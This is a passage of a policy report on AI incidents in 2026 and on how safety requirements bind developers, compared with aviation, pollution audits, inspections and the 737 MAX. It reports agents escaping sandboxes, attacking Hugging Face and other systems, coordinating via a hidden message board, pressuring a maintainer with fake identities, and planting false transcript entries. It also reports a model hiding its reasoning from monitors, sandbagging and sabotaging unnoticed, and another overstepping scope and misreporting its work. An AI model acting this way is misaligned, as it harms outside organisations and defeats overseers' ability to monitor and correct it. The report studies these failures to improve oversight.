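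The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

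AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so none had escaped. It wanted to see what they could do with an attacker's usual tools, and had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's three cases, the access was a mistake. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

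AISI's sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems as intended, so it would have passed an inspection. The failure was in validation. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21% of AISI's 43 runs with that model), and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of 35 runs). These rates are poor guides to anything beyond this test, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

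AISI made three changes during the pause in testing described earlier. First, its staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests, and network controls limit what the agents can reach. Second, AISI monitors tests as they run, with a system that can flag or block an action outside the task. Third, when designing a test, testers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and should check that the task has a permitted solution. In several of the 122 runs, a faulty prompt had made it appear to the agent that there was none.

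### Turning incidents into requirements

Each incident exposed an assumption that someone could replace with a rule.

| Incident | Assumption that proved false | Requirement that followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | An agent with no direct internet connection cannot get online | High-risk work has no route to the internet, even through another service, apart from a controlled store of web content |
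| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Staff who receive an alert will recognise a dangerous run | Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| AISI's cyber test | Agents will use the internet only to fetch the tools they need | Staff justify internet access, and live monitoring can block actions |
| AISI's cyber test | The task has a permitted solution | Testers check that the intended route works |
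| Anthropic's cyber tests | The partner's test environment is offline | Cyber tests that could reach the internet stay suspended while Anthropic adds safeguards |

People disagree about how far earlier scenarios had predicted the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), calls it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. But one of the investigators titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A member of the team behind the forum LessWrong, commenting on the forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, said they had expected AI to pursue arbitrary goals by deception but had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

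A general prediction would have been enough to write some of the requirements. Anyone who imagined an agent breaking out of a sealed environment could have written a rule against outside connections, and OpenAI already had controls meant to enforce one. OpenAI needed a harder test of whether those controls held when agents attacked every service they could reach. ExploitGym had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful ones, which would have helped, but probably not enough, since some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

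By the end of May, OpenAI had seen agents in separate tests contact each other, which few people would have thought to write a rule against. A rule to stop any run in which this happened would have ended the run of 27 June, eleven days before the agents set up the message board they used in the attack.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so the duty to pause matters more than the alert. The new network rules that OpenAI described in August did not cover the DNS gap behind September's chatbot incident.

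### What the records lack

The organisations do not count incidents in the same way. AISI's case could count as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. Anthropic grouped six runs into three incidents, and OpenAI treats the work of 700 agents as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public register of AI incidents, but a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations. Comparing developers by their number of entries would therefore reveal very little.

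Victims cannot be relied on to report the incidents that developers do not. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua. Anthropic found the cases only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure, so a developer that reports no incidents may not have searched for any.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Hugging Face investigation was a first step toward this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two initially planned, and read about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential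 details from their report. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence. About 7% contained false entries that agents had inserted, apparently as small trials. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often accepted the agents' own view of events. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved.

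The investigation's findings contradict OpenAI's account of the motive. A LessWrong commenter gave them too little credit in arguing that nobody should call the investigation independent when OpenAI could edit the report and refuse access next time. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's response and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators therefore could not examine why staff let the June run continue, something anyone writing a requirement would find especially useful to know.

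### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system because people are reluctant to confess to the body that can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A separate agency,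 the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

Voluntary reports cannot give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many near misses go unreported. Aviation gets its accident rates from mandatory accident reports and counts of flights and hours flown. AI developers could count near misses more completely than aviation does, because they can record every run automatically and search the records for both failed and successful escapes. They would have to store those records where agents cannot alter them.

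With a similar system for AI, an OpenAI engineer who saw agents getting online in May could have told a neutral body, which could have warned Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI disclosed the problem publicly on 21 July, and the actions AISI later discovered began on 25 July. AISI might have reconsidered its open internet access if it had been warned two months before those actions began instead of four days before.

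Companies have reasons not to report incidents that pilots do not have. A report might expose a security flaw or a trade secret, or be used in a lawsuit like the one California has brought against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their wording and redactions. Aviation's distinction between mistakes and accidents would partly address this problem. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have reported the events of May without penalty, but not the break-in.

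## Whether developers have kept to their own requirements

The companies whose agents attacked outside systems in 2026 already had written rules for dangerous models. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not yet published one. The promises were voluntary, and each company wrote its own framework, judged its own compliance, and could change the framework.

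### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as security and outside testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

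A zero here may mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and didn't disclose it, which it has some reason to do. The high scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI scored highest for disclosing its practices, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover.

METR's more recent comparison covers what the frameworks contain, not whether companies follow them. All twelve provide for updates. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability in tests, because a promise to halt may never take effect if the tests understate what the model can do. Only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, have both this commitment and conditions for halting development.

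Companies also report on themselves. Before a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its earlier summit promises and said it remained committed to keeping them. None of this shows what a company does when its own rules require it to stop. The best-documented case of that is OpenAI's Astra, although most of the record comes from OpenAI.

### Astra and the first pause

After testing Astra, then unreleased, in early August 2026, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model's cybersecurity capabilities had reached Critical, the top level of its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said it would invite government agencies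 and safety organisations to test it. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own model could do.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the company applied that rule as soon as it had serious doubt. But it had to pause some work on Astra, which implies that this work did not meet the new controls. If the model became this capable some weeks before the tests, OpenAI was not meeting its own requirement during those weeks and did not know it, because a threshold rule protects people only from the day someone runs the test.

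On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The two weeks were over by the time of the announcement, though press reports often date the pause to that day. OpenAI had begun stopping work after the Hugging Face break-in, starting with research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume.

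An incident prompted this pause, and the capability threshold played little part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents in the break-in, had only a High rating. The framework requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of a High model. The agents reached the internet and attacked another company, which is good evidence that the controls were inadequate, but "appropriate" is too vague for anyone to prove a violation of the framework.

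The monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated it on frontier training runs and on models its staff were using, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not applied it to every run that used tools. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

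The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. Staff then have their own 30-minute deadline, so an agent could keep working for an hour after detection even if both deadlines were met.

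OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, which produces the model's output. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but that is too high for a training run as a whole. If a run spent 60% of its computing on producing output and the rest on updating the model, monitoring would add 12% to the total. That is still a substantial addition, and a rival could avoid it by skipping the monitoring.

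OpenAI also said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

Some of the evidence for release came from traps based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same set of cyber tests and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation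 of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The fall from 56% to zero is large, but its value depends on the number of trials and on whether Astra recognised the trap.

Astra, however, was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Several of Astra's safeguards rely on reading that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

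OpenAI published this finding itself, and argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI had set no advance limit on how much harder a model's reasoning could become to monitor, so the finding could not block the release. The company did initially restrict Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that such limits also hinder organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

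It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its rule on releasing Astra, mainly because it is unclear what result would have broken it. A committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board "supposedly" has the power to halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI's posts about Astra from August and early September do not mention any decision by that committee.

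### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work on its newest models again after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use, and that OpenAI announced it on 25 September. Public products carried on as usual. OpenAI also said it would never restart the affected training run, although that run already penalised this kind of escape, and would begin a new one with more alignment work. Abandoning a run is a greater loss than delaying it, because the company loses the computing it has already spent.

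TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes the incident as a failure of both the company's containment and its kill switch, which helps explain why OpenAI needed to rebuild both before continuing.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That day, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training environment and a test in which the company's own models attacked it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is reassuring that the test could find such faults, but the public could not judge the evidence for restarting until three weeks after training had resumed.

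During the pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (28 September). The model had problems staying within the scope of its task and what the user had authorised, and accurately reporting what it had done.

This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's internal requirements can bind, since holding back a finished product loses sales. But OpenAI still had a strong model to sell, the original Astra. Outsiders also could not see what standard the new model had to meet. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University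 of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the cause. That matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has since released. The AI Security Institute found that this model can break into the institute's hardest cyber range, but this is evidence of ability and does not show whether the model keeps within its instructions. To show that it fixed the fault, OpenAI would need to report both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the pass mark, and results on new tests not used in training.

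### How the frameworks have changed

OpenAI had already revised its framework substantially in April 2025, dropping persuasion from the dangers it tracks and leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for its usage rules or for wider regulation. The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

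Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction on persuasion. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR reviewed in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation as well as misalignment, which the company began to address in a February 2025 version. Two leading developers would be unlikely to reach opposite conclusions in the same year if the science had shown that persuasion was no longer worth tracking.

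The February 2025 version was looser in other respects. Google DeepMind presented many of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. The first version did not emphasise this. Google DeepMind argued that some protections achieve little if only one company adopts them. For example, if every developer but one guards its model weights, thieves can target that one. This is a fair point about the total risk, but it also means that Google DeepMind could set aside its own requirements because a rival's protections are weaker.

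Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started with the firmest promise. As late as May 2025, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It treated a model as above a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below, so it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier model. Anthropic followed its rule in this case even though doing so was a burden. But the policy also set thresholds for more dangerous models that required stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

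In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if other developers did not, arguing that stopping while less careful developers went ahead would not make the world safer. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development if it considered itself the leader in the field and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The new version also adds commitments to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for its safety work.

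Anthropic has slowed some work even though its duty is looser. According to 北京商报, after its own incidents in the summer it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze parts of its training set-up and suspended non-essential training. The company was responding to an incident, as OpenAI was in its first pause.

### Learning from experience and avoiding a constraint

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, before agents could escape a test environment, and the original text would have barely covered training. But a company can also remove a rule because it is about to cost money and describe the change as learning. Companies explain both kinds of revision, so an explanation alone is weak evidence that a revision was justified.

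The timing of a revision is more informative, because a company has much more to gain from loosening a threshold the week before a launch than a year before any model comes near it. Outsiders can check the timing if the company publishes the dates of its tests and revisions.

Whether the change loosened or tightened the rule also matters, though less than it first seems. The new monitoring uses a lot of OpenAI's computing power, so the company probably didn't adopt it just to escape a constraint. A developer can also loosen a rule because of something it has learned. If it finds that a safeguard catches nothing that is missed by two others that use fewer resources, dropping that safeguard is sensible. The developer should be able to publish the measurements that support this finding, and they should predate the decision.

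The best evidence would come from applying the old and new versions of the framework to the same model. If the old version would block a release and the new one would allow it, the developer could publish both results and explain why the second is right. Outsiders would then know that the revision changed the outcome and could focus on the reason for it. If both versions led to the same decision for several models in a row, the suspicion that the developer revised the framework to avoid a requirement would be much weaker.

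By these standards, OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 looks mostly like learning. While Astra was awaiting release, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. The timing was suspicious, but it then rated Astra Critical under the existing definition. The April 2025 decision on persuasion is harder to judge, though measurements of how close OpenAI's models were to the old persuasion threshold would help.

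Anthropic's change doesn't fit neatly into either category. The company argued that the constraint was futile if nobody else accepted it, not that its safeguards had become good enough or that the danger was smaller than it had thought. This is an openly stated reason to avoid a constraint, and whether it is a good one depends on how rivals respond when one company stops.

### Competition between developers

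A simple game shows why a company might continue even if it would prefer everyone to pause. In the table below, companies A and B each choose whether to pause. Each cell gives invented numbers for the value of the outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better to continue whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise to pause does not help, because each company gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other does.

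The result depends on how much a company gains by continuing alone. Suppose customers would distrust a company that continued while its rival paused, so that continuing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each company now prefers to do whatever the other does, and A should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. The companies then need a reliable way to see what the other is doing more than they need a penalty for continuing.

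Many employees of frontier developers have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

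Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July. It later reached 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Stan points out that it asks only to make sure that slowing down is possible later, not for anyone to slow down now.

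One objection is that some signatories run the companies and could slow them without waiting for the US government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly agrees. He signed, but would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

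In a comment published with the statement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao went further than the statement itself, writing that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped unilaterally, and it did so again in September. The table leaves out some of the reasons it stopped. OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, researchers had resigned, and warnings from former staff were spreading widely. A company that ignores such events may lose the people it needs to compete.

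But OpenAI also lost less by pausing than it might if it had to stop for a serious unsolved problem. One pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and the company could keep selling its existing models during both. A developer can probably make up a delay of that length. If a fault took six months to fix while rivals released several new models, the loss from stopping would be much closer to the one in the table. No frontier developer has yet faced that choice in public.

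## How other industries made safety requirements binding

Factories, oil companies and aircraft makers also lose money when they stop work, but governments have long tried to make them meet safety requirements. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from case histories, in which a disaster led to a new institution while much else was also changing. The evidence is better for outside audits and government inspections, because researchers have studied cases where chance decided which companies were affected.

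### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, and they put a randomly chosen half under a new system with four parts:

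- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The audits under the old system were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably took no readings.

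Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28% and reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. The pollution result is less secure than the one about honesty because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell by almost half.

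The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction under honest audits came from the worst polluters, probably because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

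Under the old system, an auditor could already lose its certification for a false report and could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, but hardly anyone checked. The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, though, which suggests that the bonus helped.

More inspection without better information achieved much less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested extra government inspections in the same state. The trial covered 960 plants, 481 of which received the extra visits, according to J-PAL's summary. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits went to plants at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrates on the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Simulations suggested that inspections targeted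 by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as random ones.

### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others from the same industries and regions. As Levine told Congress that year, inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or firms' survival. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than firms' own records, because firms often keep fuller records after an inspection, which can look like a rise in injuries.

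The study fell just short of being a randomised trial because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names and had to find similar firms for comparison. A US Department of Labor review therefore rates the causal evidence as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery, with 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that selection for the inspection list cut serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection cut serious injuries by 9% over five years.

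The 3% figure deserves more weight because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. It probably understates the effect of an inspection, though, because about a fifth of the workplaces on the list were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but by less than the California study suggested.

### Offshore oil and the burden of proof

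In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Workers on the night shift had tried to restart a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing. Government inspectors had visited the platform only the month before, according to Vielvoye's (1990) report on the public inquiry. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, called such inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety".

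Until then, operators had followed detailed rules and inspectors had looked for breaches. Britain now made each operator submit a safety case showing that it had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an offshore installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case. HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had also been responsible for promoting oil production.

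The effect of this reform is hard to judge. In the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. The evaluation estimated the industry's costs at £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

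*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, examines leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions like the one on Piper Alpha. It finds that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% in total, after allowing for the age, type and location of installations. But its data begin after the reform and include no comparison group, and the trend is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the price of oil. The year-by-year estimates stay near the 1995 level until about 2004, and most of the decline comes in the second half of the 2000s. The reform took effect in 1993 and may have needed time to work, but after such a delay many other changes could also explain the decline.

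### Drug approval and evidence before sale

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object to the company's safety evidence within a set time. The company did not have to show that the drug worked. Then doctors in Europe and elsewhere linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The drug had stayed off the American market largely because one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence.

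Congress responded by requiring companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. They could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA hadn't objected. A company usually agrees with the FDA on the main measure of success before its final trials begin, so it can't easily switch to a more flattering one afterwards.

The FDA then reviewed some 3,400 older products that had reached the market without proof that they worked, and judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. This is good evidence that the earlier rules let through drugs the new ones would have stopped. It is less clear whether patients were better off overall. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics pointed out that the number was already falling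 before 1962 and also fell in other countries.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing its own inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the scheme after the Three Mile Island accident. These resident inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant at any time. The commission pays them and moves them to another site after some years so that they do not become too close to the staff. Government examiners work similarly inside the largest American banks.

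Inspectors who find a problem still need an agency willing to act on it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Some months earlier, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision.

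Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but did not force it to fix them in time.

There is some evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. The economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser reported in 2020 that Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district than on similar banks that are not the largest in theirs. The loans of the banks that received more attention were less risky, and those banks were no less profitable. This is more convincing than a comparison of banks before and after a reform, because both groups faced the same economy. Nobody has comparable evidence for resident nuclear inspectors, because serious reactor accidents are rare.

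### Boilers and the insurer's inspector

In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died. The following year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Suppose a boiler has a 1% chance of exploding in a year, and an explosion would cause $1 million of damage. If a $2,000 inspection halves that chance, it saves the insurer $5,000 in expected claims. This gives the insurer a reason to look carefully for faults, unlike an auditor who depends on the owner for repeat business.

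A boiler owner who disliked the result of an insurer's inspection could go uninsured. These inspections became much harder to avoid once states required owners to have a certificate and accepted insurers' inspections as grounds for issuing one. Massachusetts led other states in adopting detailed boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905.

Boiler explosions became much rarer, but the insurers were not the only reason. Over the same period, manufacturers adopted better steel and replaced rivets with welding, and engineers agreed on common design codes. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance, in which case insured boilers would have had a better record even without the inspections.

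### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Good Morning America reports that critics said this arrangement created a conflict of interest with the 737 MAX.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

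The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing employees who performed checks on the FAA's behalf had failed to report important information to the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test but did not report it. In a 2016 survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

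After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix, yet the agency let it keep flying. The committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee also found that production pressure had played a part.

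The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". Like the lift brake in Liang's example, the aircraft met a criterion that was too weak. An independent inspector who checked only for compliance might have passed it too, so independence would have helped most by getting the simulator result to someone willing to change the criterion.

Aviation has long relied on delegation, and flying became much safer while the FAA was using it, so the two crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. But the 737 MAX's certification had the same weakness as Gujarat's old audits, because the people doing the checking depended on the company they were checking. A December 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who may act for it at a manufacturer and prohibited companies from interfering with those people's work.

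### How binding each arrangement was

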